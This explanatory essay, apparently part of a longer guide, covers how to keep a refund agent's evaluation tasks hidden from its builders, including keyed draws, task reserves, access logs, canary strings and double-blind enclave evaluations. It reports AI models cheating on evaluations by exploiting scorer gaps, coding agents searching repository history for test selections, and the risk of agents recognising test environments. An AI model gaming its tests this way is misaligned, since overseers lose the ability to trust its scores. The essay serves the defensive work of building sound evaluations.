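Showing builders the key would reveal every later draw made with it, unless those draws also depend on a future lottery result. To avoid this, the evaluators can use a separate key for each month, publish the hashes of all twelve in January, and reveal one key at a time. They can also limit what the auditor sees by hashing each task separately rather than the pool as one file, listing the hashes with the task IDs and strata, and publishing a hash of that list. The auditor can then rerun the draw from the list and read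 only the 50 selected tasks, while the other 450 stay hidden.

### Where fresh tasks come from

Evaluators need to replace tasks that leave the pool. They can write a reserve of tasks, generate tasks from templates with secret settings, or base tasks on material newer than the system under test.

A reserve of pre-written tasks gives evaluators the most control over what each task tests. The NitiBench+ organisers run their public ranking on 500 hidden questions, have released another 498 for developers to practise on, and hold the remaining 672 in reserve to replace the hidden ones if they leak.

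The main drawback is the work of writing replacement tasks. Cruz and Aji call good tasks the scarce resource in their plan, and suggest awards and a citable publication to attract task writers. If the company retires all 50 tasks each month, it needs 600 new ones a year, more than it wrote initially.

A reserve can also be large in total but have too few questions in some areas. The hidden NitiBench+ test takes 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law, and the practice set is divided the same way. The smallest area, securities and finance, has only 56 questions in total, so few or none can be left in reserve. Replacing the full test would require new questions in that area, even though the reserve has 672 questions and the test has only 500.

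Tasks in a reserve also go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues based an earlier benchmark on Thai law as it stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the benchmark's citations no longer matched the current text. If the refund company cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14, some approved answers in its reserve become wrong, and the evaluators have to find them before the next draw.

Generating tasks with a program takes much less work than writing them by hand. For the refund agent, a program could take a template (a customer wants to return an item), fill in the purchase date, price, condition of the goods and any special promise from a shop assistant, and work out the right answer from the policy. The evaluators keep the settings and random seed secret, and can produce as many versions as they like.

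*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for part of a regularly updated benchmark. One program makes logic puzzles about people standing in a line, and another puts common spelling mistakes into summaries of new research papers for the model to correct.

However, a builder or a model can learn the template. After practising on enough returns, the agent may handle any combination of date and price but fail when a customer wants to exchange a gift without a receipt, because no template covers that. White and colleagues make a similar point about an older test that other researchers had refreshed by changing the numbers in its maths problems. The new problems were still very similar to what a model had probably seen in training, and they didn't get harder as models improved.

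ArxivRoll uses a generator to turn short passages from recent research papers in eight fields into new multiple-choice questions. The model has to put shuffled sentences back in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or pick the sentence that comes next. To check the generator, Liang and colleagues rebuilt the computer-science questions 32 times from the same papers and gave each version to the same model. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of less than one point. That is reassuring, but chance alone would produce roughly the same variation on tests of 2,000 to 3,000 questions. With a monthly draw of 50 tasks, the standard deviation from chance would be about six points.

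A system's training data can't contain material newer than the system, so last month's real complaints are an obvious source for the company. The material loses this advantage as soon as builders move to a newer model. Liang and colleagues made their first set from papers posted between April and September 2024, but also used it to test models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose training data may well include those papers. The questions were still new to these models, but a model that has memorized a paper can put its sentences in order without understanding them. Inside a company, the evaluators also have to withdraw new complaints before builders read them in the support system.

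New material can also change how hard the test is. White and colleagues compared scores before and after two updates of LiveBench. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997, but the average score of the models present throughout fell by about 1.2%. They took this to mean that the benchmark was getting harder, which fits their policy of replacing the oldest and easiest tasks first. For the refund company, a product launch or the Christmas rush could have a larger effect. If the agent scores 40% in November and 35% in January on tasks drawn from new complaints each time, the evaluators can't tell from those two scores whether the agent got worse or the complaints got harder. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to changing benchmarks in general, and also object to the effort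 of maintaining them.

For the refund agent, a mix of generated and human-written tasks is probably best. Generated tasks can cover the routine cases, where small differences in dates and amounts decide the answer, and people can spend their time writing the unusual ones. Comparing both kinds with recent complaints would show whether each still resembles what customers ask.

### What existing designs keep hidden

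The four benchmarks keep different things secret, and for different lengths of time.

| Design | What developers can't see | For how long | What happens to used tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Olympiad, proposed by Cruz and Aji | The tasks, and even what types of task there are | Until scoring is over | Organisers publish them with the scoring code |
| ArxivRoll, by Liang and colleagues | The questions, though the generator is public | Until the evaluation, about every six months | Organisers publish them and mark them as expired |
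| NitiBench+, by Akarajaradwong and colleagues | The 500 test questions and the 672 in reserve | Permanently | They stay in use unless they leak |
| LiveBench, by White and colleagues | The newest questions, about a sixth of the total | One month | They stay in the public set until an update replaces them |

LLM Olympiad is the only one of these that also hides the types of task. Developers would know the input format, the time limits and the general scoring rules, but not whether they will face extraction, reasoning or something else, which makes it much harder to specialise in particular tasks. A company can copy this only in part, because its builders know that the agent handles refunds. But they don't need to know how many tasks concern damaged goods or which odd cases the evaluators have thought of.

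Cruz and Aji have not yet run such an event. Their suggested timetable takes 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of scoring, which suits an annual exam. For a monthly test, the evaluators would have to write tasks continuously to keep the pool stocked, so that each round needs only a freeze, a draw and a run.

ArxivRoll generates its questions automatically, but it has still had to shrink its test sets to limit the cost of running the models. The first set has about 8,500 questions in computer science alone, while the sets labelled 2025a and 2026a each have about 1,100 across all eight fields. Using each task only once is the simplest rule for a company to administer, since nobody has to decide whether a task has been exposed too often. But it requires a cheap supply of new tasks, and ArxivRoll's public generator lets any developer produce unlimited practice questions of the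 same type.

LiveBench offers the least protection against a builder who wants to coach, because developers can read about five-sixths of the questions at any time. The updates mainly guard against new models having seen old test questions in training. White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of the questions in each update, which would renew the whole set in about six months. The first update only added questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. An in-house version would have to keep all the current tasks hidden.

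NitiBench+ gives builders a practice set and keeps the test itself hidden. The practice set matches the hidden test in its mix of legal areas and in how many questions rest on laws that have since changed. The two sets share no questions. Across 13 models, scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and never by more than 0.16. If a new model does much better on the practice set than on the hidden one, its developers have probably trained it on the practice questions. The company could split its own tasks in the same way.

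The comparison would reveal a leak of the hidden questions less easily, because the leak would raise the hidden score and might mask an advantage the model already had on the practice set. The organisers also plan to use the reserve only after a leak. Until then, every model is tested on the same 500 questions, so developers who submit many versions can still learn from the scores. A monthly draw from the combined 1,172 hidden questions would slow this down but would also expose the reserve.

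Public benchmarks also have a reason to publish their used tasks, because outsiders can't check a score without seeing the questions. Companies don't share this reason. In their study of satellite images, Cioppa and colleagues describe the sealed exam as a golden sample with a time limit, and they accept the contamination of later models in exchange for an open audit. They contrast it with procurement tests, where the buyer never releases the data to any vendor, before or after the decision. An in-house pool is closer to procurement. The company can show the tasks to one auditor who is bound to confidentiality, then return most of them to the pool.

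## Why is a rotation that the builders can see no defence?

A random draw protects a test only from people who can't predict it. A builder who can read the key, the schedule or the selection code before the freeze can know which 50 tasks will be in next month's test, even though they were chosen at random. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a test set developers already know is no longer random from their point of view.

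### What builders gain from knowing the draw

The refund company has a pool of 500 tasks and runs 50 of them each month. Its agent's true pass rate is 40%. If builders coach a task by putting the approved answer where the agent can find it, the agent passes that task every time but gets no better at anything else.

If the builders know which 50 tasks have been drawn, they coach the agent on them and its score rises from 40% to 100%, but it still handles only 40% of customers' requests.

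If builders know the pool but not the draw, they can coach a share c of the pool and wait. Each task in the draw then has probability c of being a coached one, which the agent always passes, and it passes the others 40% of the time. The expected score is

c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.6c

Coaching 50 tasks gives 46%, coaching 250 gives 70%, and coaching all 500 gives 100%.

If both the pool and the draw stay secret, builders can coach only the tasks that reached them earlier. Suppose 20 tasks leaked to them through bug tickets and are still in the pool. The expected score is then 42.4%, and it returns to 40% once the evaluators retire those 20 tasks.

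Coaching therefore takes more work when the draw is secret, but it is still possible. Coaching fifty tasks adds 60 points if builders know the draw and six points if they know only the pool. This tenfold difference is the size of the pool divided by the size of the draw. It shrinks over time, because builders who know each draw have to coach a new set every month, while a coached task in a known pool remains useful for as long as it stays there. If no task repeats for ten months, both groups end up coaching the same 500 tasks.

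The formula also assumes that builders choose at random which tasks to coach. A builder who has the whole pool can run the agent on it first and coach only the 300 tasks it fails. If the agent reliably passes the other 200, coaching 250 of the failures raises the expected score to 90%, and coaching all 300 raises it to 100%. A coding agent that needs two minutes per task could finish all 300 in ten hours.

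### How a rotation becomes visible

Few evaluators would deliberately give builders the key, but there are several ways to reveal the draw by accident.

One easy mistake is to use the date as the seed, the starting number for a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a script that uses "2026-11" will pick the same 50 tasks for a builder who runs it in October as for an evaluator who runs it in November. Using the exact second of the draw is not much safer. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so a builder who knows which tasks were drawn last month can try each second until one reproduces that draw. If the matching second is midnight on the first of the month, the builder can probably guess the next seed too.

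Evaluators can also leave the selection in a configuration file, since the test program has to read it from somewhere. If the file is in a shared repository, builders can look up November's tasks in October. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't help, because version control keeps earlier copies. Askarbekuly and colleagues found that coding agents do look there.

Some rotations repeat. If the evaluators split the 500 tasks into ten sets and use one each month, January's set returns in November. A builder who kept notes on January's failures can prepare for its return without access to any file.

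Logs are probably the hardest of these leaks to close. Even if the evaluators run the test on their own machines, the agent sends each customer's message to a language model, and the company's ordinary monitoring may store those messages where builders look for bugs. If another company hosts the model, that company can log them too. Truong and colleagues consider this a greater risk than leaks from human exams, because people have limited memories, while every call to a hosted model includes the full test input.

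Builders can usually learn a task from the logs only after its first use. They can still exploit it if the task goes back into the pool, or if the evaluators plan to test a second version on the same draw a week later. Evaluators who want to compare several versions should freeze all of them before the first run.

A rotation that builders can see may mislead managers more than a fixed test would. If a score keeps rising on the same 200 tasks, an experienced manager will suspect that the builders have adapted to them, but the same rise on "this month's new tasks" looks like real progress. With half the pool coached, the monthly score would vary around 70% by about six points, much as a score without coaching would. Comparing one month with the next wouldn't reveal the coaching, because both draws come from the same pool.

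The evaluators can check by writing 50 tasks that have never been in the pool. The agent should score about 40% on these and 70% on the regular draw. The standard error of that difference is about 9.5 points, so a 30-point gap is unlikely to be chance. But the new tasks might be harder, so the evaluators should also run both sets on a version of the agent from before the coaching.

### A model of the secret test

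Economists study such situations as games, in which each party chooses its best action given what it knows. Truong, Wang and colleagues apply this approach to AI benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation*. The manuscript has a NeurIPS 2026 footer, but its code is still at an anonymous address, as is usual during review, so it is safer to treat it as a preprint.

Their game is between a public-spirited evaluator and an outside model developer, but it also fits evaluators and builders in one company. It has three stages:

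1. The evaluators announce how they will select tasks and how they will score them.
2. The builders, knowing these rules, choose a version of the agent.
3. The evaluators make the selection, using chance if the rules call for it, and publish the score.

The builders want a high score. The evaluators want a version that serves customers well, which they measure as

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)

where θ is the version, f(θ) is how well it does on task f, and μ(f) is how much that task matters, for instance its share of real requests. In the paper, a task can be anything from a single prompt to a whole set of questions. The simplest way to apply it here is to count each of the company's five skills, such as returns or billing errors, as one task.

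Neither the builders nor the evaluators know every task that matters. Builders who read customers' complaints all day may know of some that the evaluators have missed.

Truong and colleagues first prove that if a published, fixed test leaves out anything that customers might need, no scoring rule can guarantee that builders will choose the best version. Suppose the published test covers returns, late deliveries and billing errors. Version A scores 92% on these and 30% on account changes, while version B scores 90% and 80%. The builders submit A. If half of all requests are about account changes, A handles 61% of requests and B would have handled 85%.

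The proof constructs a case of this kind, in which the missing task matters enough to outweigh the whole test. If account changes were only 1% of requests, A would be the right choice. The theorem therefore shows that a published test can mislead builders, but not how often it does.

The second result concerns a secret test. The evaluators keep their collection of tasks hidden, pick one at random and use the result as the score. The builders don't know what is in the collection, so they have to guess. Let π(f) be the weight they give to task f in that guess. Their best strategy is to maximise the agent's average performance under π, and the loss to the evaluators is then at most

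4B · TV(μ, π)

B is the most that the choice of version can change the score on any one task, which is 1 if scores run from 0 to 100%. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. If the builders' guess matches what customers need, the distance is zero and the builders choose the version that is best for customers.

Suppose customers' requests are 40% returns, 20% late deliveries, 20% billing errors, 10% account changes and 10% damaged goods. The builders expect returns to make up 50% of the test, and account changes and damaged goods only 5% each. The distance is 0.1, so the loss is at most 40 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee when the guess is fairly accurate. At a distance of 0.25 the formula allows a loss of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Part of the weakness comes from the proof, which bounds the difference more loosely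 than necessary. A tighter calculation halves the constant to 2B, which lowers the bound in this example to 20 points.

The result depends on the assumptions that builders care only about their expected score, hold consistent beliefs about what the test contains, and can find the version that scores best under those beliefs. Truong and colleagues relax the last assumption by letting builders learn from a limited sample of n tasks, and the additional loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They concede that builders' beliefs are not always measurable or consistent. In the model, every gain on a task also counts as a real improvement, so the result covers task specialisation but not copying answers into a prompt.

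In this model, keeping the collection secret protects the test. A builder who knows all 500 tasks and wants the highest expected score will maximise their average score on those 500, whether the evaluators run all of them, 50 at random or just one. In a single round, a random draw from a known pool therefore gives builders the same incentive as publishing the pool and scoring every task in it.

Builders work on tasks outside the pool only if they don't know exactly which tasks are in it. Truong and colleagues prove that a secret test rewards work on strictly more kinds of task than any published one, provided that the developer knows everything the evaluator knows and more, and thinks some of the extra tasks might be on the test. So if the evaluators forgot to include gift exchanges, a builder who suspects that they are on the test will still work on them. A builder who has seen the pool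 knows that they aren't, and no longer has that reason to work on them.

In a simulation, Truong and colleagues used the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test, to estimate eight underlying skills. The evaluator could use only the 90 tasks, out of 400, that required no more than four of these skills. A simulated developer then divided a fixed capacity among the eight skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the resulting model stayed well short of the best possible one, however many tasks were published. When the evaluator kept them secret, the developer came close to the best possible model, but only if it knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks. A developer with a narrow view of what matters gained much less from additional samples.

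No real developers took part, and the simulated one followed the theory's assumptions. The simulation therefore suggests how large the effect would be if those assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether builders behave this way. The theory also becomes less favourable over repeated rounds, as developers learn what the evaluator tends to ask.

### When builders may as well know the test

Secrecy matters less as the known pool grows. Suppose the company publishes a generator that can produce 120,000 return requests by combining 60 purchase dates, 100 prices, five conditions of the goods and four kinds of promise from a shop assistant. At ten minutes per task, a person could coach the agent on 500 tasks by hand in about two weeks, but 120,000 would take about ten years. It would be much easier to make the agent apply the returns policy correctly, which is what the company wanted.

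Truong and colleagues accept that an evaluator could remove the incentive to game the test if its tasks covered everything relevant. But that coverage is hard to achieve, because even a very large generator tests only what its templates include.

Sometimes it is better to tell people exactly what the test contains. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains why by comparing tests with speed checks. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $1 a mile to a driver. If the police keep their positions secret and the fine is $20, the expected fine for speeding is $2 a mile, so drivers go slowly everywhere. If the fine is only $5, the expected fine is 50 cents a mile, and drivers speed along the whole road. The police would then do better to announce where they are, because drivers would at least slow down for those 10 miles.

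Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how hard learning and monitoring are. Evaluators should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning hard, while a vaguer standard works better for those who learn easily. A small team with far more to fix than it can manage belongs to the first group. If each problem is too unlikely to be tested next month to justify two weeks of work, a secret test may not motivate the team to fix any of them. For example, if a new law requires the agent to tell customers about their right to cancel, the evaluators should announce that they will test this and give the builders examples.

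Evaluators can also reveal what they measure but hide how much each part counts. The idea dates back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham proposed civil service exams in which candidates would not know which part of the field the questions would cover. He expected this to make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, worked out when hiding the weights succeeds. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. There are two types of worker, each finding a different task easier, and only the worker knows which type they are. The employer wants a balance, but the worker tends to concentrate on the easier task. No simple linear pay formula announced in advance, or choice of such formulas, gets both types to put effort into both tasks.

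The remedy they study is to choose between two formulas by coin toss after the worker has done the work. Suppose a builder has ten weeks, and each week adds 2 points to the refund score or 1.8 points to the billing score. If the two scores count equally, ten weeks on refunds raises the total by 10 points and ten weeks on billing raises it by 9, so the builder ignores billing. If a coin toss instead decides which score counts for 80% and which for 20%, ten weeks on refunds raises the total by either 16 points or 4, while an even split raises it by either 9.8 or 9.2. The even split is half a point worse on average but much safer, so a cautious builder chooses it.

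This works only if the worker dislikes risk, and the employer has to pay more to compensate for the added risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some announced formula is better than the coin toss if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, is not cautious enough, or works for an employer who doesn't value balance very much. The coin toss is more attractive if the worker only slightly prefers one task, if the employer can measure performance accurately, or if errors in measuring the two tasks tend to go in the same direction. When the errors are independent, paying equally for both tasks averages some of them out, and the coin toss loses part of that benefit.

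Automated builders may well not meet the condition about caution. A coding agent that maximises its expected score would choose refunds in this example, because 10 is more than 9.5. Hiding the weights gives it no reason to work on billing. With such a builder, requiring a minimum score in each skill would be simpler, and the company can announce that rule.

### Public method, secret key

The evaluators don't have to hide how the draw works. Cryptographers design ciphers on the assumption that an opponent knows everything except the key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The keyed draw in the previous section follows the same rule, so builders can read the code, the steps of a round and the rule for retiring tasks, and still can't compute the next selection without the key.

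Evaluators can check their scheme by imagining that a builder has read all their documentation and every program they use. If that builder could list next month's tasks, the scheme relies on the secrecy of something other than the key, such as the format of a seed or the location of a file. Such details are harder to replace than a key once they leak. The pool must also stay secret, because builders who know it can still score 70% by coaching on 250 tasks, even without the key.

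In their paper on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend a similar division. They would publish the design, including what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so, and keep content such as the questions and answers private. Their precedent is the SAT, the American college admission test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

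The paper is less clear about scoring. It lists the rule for matching answers as private content in one place and scoring criteria as public design in another. A company can reasonably publish the criteria and hide the checker's code. Builders should know that the agent has to issue the refund as well as promise it, but they don't need to know which words or database entries the checker looks for.

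Publishing the mix of customers' requests could even help. In the model of the secret test, the possible loss grows with the gap between what builders expect and what customers need. If the evaluators tell builders that 10% of customers write about damaged goods, and that the test follows the same proportions, that gap should shrink. The builders then have a reason to work on damaged goods even though they have seen none of the tasks.

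### The emissions test that cars could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel scandal involved cars that performed well only under a known test procedure. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level on the road. A US House of Representatives committee memo (2015) put the number of cars in the United States with the affected 2.0-litre engines at about 480,000.

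Popular Science's *EPA announces more testing to catch cheaters like Volkswagen* reports that, according to the EPA, the cars detected that they were being tested from signs such as the surrounding temperature and the position of the steering wheel. Rotating among several published driving cycles would probably not have caught them, because the software could have recognised each cycle, or just the laboratory.

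The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later, Byron Bunker, who directed the agency's compliance division, wrote to car manufacturers (*EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker, 2015). He told them to expect additional tests using any driving cycles and conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use, and warned that testing might take longer and put more miles on the cars. He named no cycle, so manufacturers had no particular pattern to program for, though he did not call the new tests secret. The EPA already had the power to run them under existing regulations, which the letter cited.

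The agency kept its standard cycles and ran the new tests alongside them. A company can do the same, using a known set of tasks for routine comparisons and a hidden draw to check whether the results carry over to other tasks. But a hidden draw has the same weakness as the laboratory test if the test environment is easy to recognise. Suppose every order number in the refund company's mock database begins with 999, while real ones never do. A builder could add a rule that makes the agent check its work three times whenever it sees such a number, and the score would rise whichever 50 tasks the evaluators drew. The mock orders therefore have to look like real ones, including their numbers.

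## Who should hold the tasks, and how can anyone trust a test they cannot read?

A keyed draw protects the refund company's test only while builders can't reach the tasks, the answers or the key. The safest rule is to show people only what their job requires. For a pool of 500 tasks and a monthly draw of 50, that could mean the following:

| Item | Who may see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Task writers, evaluators and one outside reviewer | A builder who has read a task will remember it when deciding what to fix |
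| Approved answers | The task's writer and the evaluators who check and score it | An answer is short and easy to paste into a prompt or a training file |
| Scorer | Evaluators (builders see the criteria but not the code) | A builder who knows which database entry the checker looks for can produce it without helping the customer |
| Draw key | A security officer, who enters it after the freeze | An evaluator who can compute the draw early might hint at what is coming |
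| Transcripts | Evaluators and the reviewer | They contain the customer's messages, and so most of the task |
| Item-level results | Evaluators and the reviewer | They show which change helped with which task |
| Overall result | Builders and managers | They need it to decide on a release |

Item-level results can reveal the answers even though they contain no text. Suppose all 50 tasks ask only whether a customer qualifies for a refund. A builder who submits a version that always answers yes, and then sees which tasks it passed, knows all 50 answers. From the total alone, the builder would learn only how many answers are yes.

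### Keeping the builders out

Evaluators should report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. Suppose the agent fails its test two days before a launch, and the head of product sets the evaluators' pay. People will soon complain to the evaluators that some of the failed tasks were unfair. Some of those complaints may be right, but nobody will look as hard for unfair tasks among the ones the agent passed. A company of ten people can't set up a separate evaluation department, but it can give the task pool to someone who doesn't work on the agent, such as the head of customer support.

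The pool also needs its own storage and logins. A coding agent often runs with the permissions of the engineer who started it, so it can open any file the engineer can. The program that runs the test should have a separate login that works only during a round. System administrators can often read every disk in the company, so the evaluators should encrypt the tasks and keep the key themselves.

The storage system should record each time a person or program opens a task, in a log that neither builders nor evaluators can edit. The log won't prevent a leak, but it shows which tasks were exposed. If someone used a builder's login to open 12 of the 500 tasks in August, the evaluators can retire those 12 and keep the rest.

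Logs don't record tasks that leak by another route, such as a screenshot in a bug ticket. To catch these leaks, evaluators can put a unique mark in each task, usually a canary string, which is a long random code with a warning not to train on the text. *The benchmark leak* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, explains how to check a model for one. The evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to the code with the probabilities it assigns to random codes of the same length. If the real code is much more probable, the model was probably trained on it. Anyone who wants to hide a leak can delete the code before training, but the post argues that most contamination is accidental.

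A code at the top of a file disappears when an engineer copies only the customer's message. An unusual invented name for the customer is more likely to survive, and the evaluators can search tickets, prompts and training data for all 500 names every week. They can also add decoy tasks, which they never score, and put a made-up reference code in each approved answer. If the agent ever gives a customer that code, the decoy has leaked. Either kind of mark may be lost if someone asks a language model to rewrite the task.

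### Keeping the agent away from the scorer

The agent can also find answers during the test without a builder's help. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this evaluation cheating, which they define as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The model either finds information that gives away the solution or satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. They searched CAISI's own logs for three sets of tasks and found that the model had solved the task by cheating in between 0.1% and 4.8% of them, though these figures are lower bounds.

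CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends limiting internet access where the task allows it, protecting the files used in scoring, and adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. It also advises evaluators to state their rules clearly in the task. Otherwise the score may partly reflect how each model interprets an ambiguous rule.

The refund company can follow most of this advice by using two machines. The agent works on the first, which has the mock order database. When the agent stops, the evaluators copy the database and the transcript to the second machine. That machine holds the answers and the scorer, and the agent can't reach it.

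The evaluators still need to check how the agent passed. Reading every transcript takes a long time, so CAISI uses language models to flag suspicious ones for people to review. The models were more reliable when they had the intended solution. But if another company hosts the reviewing model, that company receives both the task and its answer.

### When another company hosts the model

The same difficulty affects the test itself, since the provider of a hosted model receives every test message and is also a builder, training the next version of the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators can avoid this by downloading open-weight models and running them on their own machines. Developers of the leading proprietary models rarely hand over a copy.

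Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on providers' promises not to log the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential". All three work at Google and also co-wrote *Double Blind Evals*, but that paper warns that test data could still enter training by accident. Scale AI, which sells training data and also runs private leaderboards, goes further and, according to Truong and colleagues, blocks models that may already have seen its prompts through earlier access.

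The refund company can't be that strict, since it would have to change provider after its first test. It can instead keep 50 tasks that it never sends to the provider until the next model comes out, then compare that model's score on them with its score on tasks sent before. With 50 tasks in each group, the comparison would reveal only a large leak.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither side had to show the other its secrets. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, evaluated it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied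 the software, PySyft. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts.

The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also contains a secret from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the running software. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip is running that exact software.

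The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps:

1. The model owner prepares the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One side starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash and checks that the software is what they agreed on.
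4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the test.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews the other's visible code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

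AVERI never saw the weights. Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted and graded the responses itself. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and took no payment, and that nobody published a safety score.

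The pilot did not fully meet its design. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap, which matters because the code that runs a model has to handle the prompts in readable form.

Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. The source code is public, but each build includes private signing keys. Google's services sign and verify the report on what the enclave is running. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud provider, as long as the provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot the cloud provider and the model's owner were the same company, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, though much less than if it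 had sent the prompts in the usual way.

Developers can still know what kind of test to expect when the prompts are hidden. MLCommons has released 1,200 demonstration prompts for AILuminate, whose full test has more than 24,000, so a developer can practise on similar material. The signature also can't show that customers get the same model as the one in the enclave. And because no score has been published, the pilot provides no evidence on whether secrecy changes the result.

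Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing measurements by NVIDIA. They describe legal agreements and code review as the main burden. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, used a public model and public data, so neither side risked exposing confidential material. For a company with 50 refund tasks a month, a contract with the provider is more realistic until providers offer enclaves as a standard service.

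An in-house scheme also has to hide tests from colleagues, which the pilot didn't attempt. Google says in the safety guidance and the Gemini 3 Pro model card, both described in the first section, that it does this for some evaluations. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't show who could open the files or whether anyone broke the rule. An outside reviewer could find out more by reading the access logs and searching the training data for marked tasks.

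### Faults that nobody outside can find

Restricting who can read a test leaves fewer people to notice its faults. The history of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of 500 programming tasks, shows how many faults careful reviewers can miss. Each task comes from a real problem in an open-source project, and the model has to change the code so that it passes automatic tests the model hasn't seen. Three experts independently reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

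OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers looked at each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test, for example, required a function whose name the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for something the description hadn't asked for at all. The other seven had various faults.

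The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the tasks that a strong model found difficult. But the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been faulty tasks. OpenAI's sample was also unlikely to include tasks that are too lenient, since a model usually passes those.

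Leaks give builders a bigger advantage when tasks are faulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. At the refund company, if the scorer requires a reason code that the instructions don't mention, an honest builder's agent will fail, but a builder who has seen the scorer can add the code.

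OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and, in February 2026, recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Under the same questioning, models showed fewer and milder signs of having memorised SWE-bench Pro's answers, and none reproduced a complete fix. This is evidence about contamination, not about whether the tests in SWE-bench Pro are sound. OpenAI also called for more privately written benchmarks.

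The audit therefore supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. Models had memorised the tasks because the tasks were public. But readers can check OpenAI's complaints only because they can look up the tasks it names, and they have reason to check, since OpenAI develops models and has an interest in which tests people use. If the refund company's builders complained that the hidden test was unfair, a manager would have to take either their word or the evaluators'.

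Hidden tests also keep builders from seeing the failures they need for debugging. An engineer who learns only that October's version failed can't tell whether to look at refund amounts or late deliveries. The evaluators can write a new example of the same fault to share and keep the original hidden. This takes time and still reveals something about the test, so the evaluators should record it as exposure.

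### Evaluators with something to gain

A secret test can also be written to favor certain models. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises this objection to data companies that run private leaderboards. Its main example is Scale AI, which lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers and also ranks their models. A company that sells training data has an incentive to write tests on which its customers' models do well, and outsiders can't read the tests to check whether it has done so.

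The post also argues that a company can favour its customers without meaning to if the same people write training data and judge the test. It illustrates this with an experiment in which two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stand in for two such companies. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. The two trained models then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged the results.

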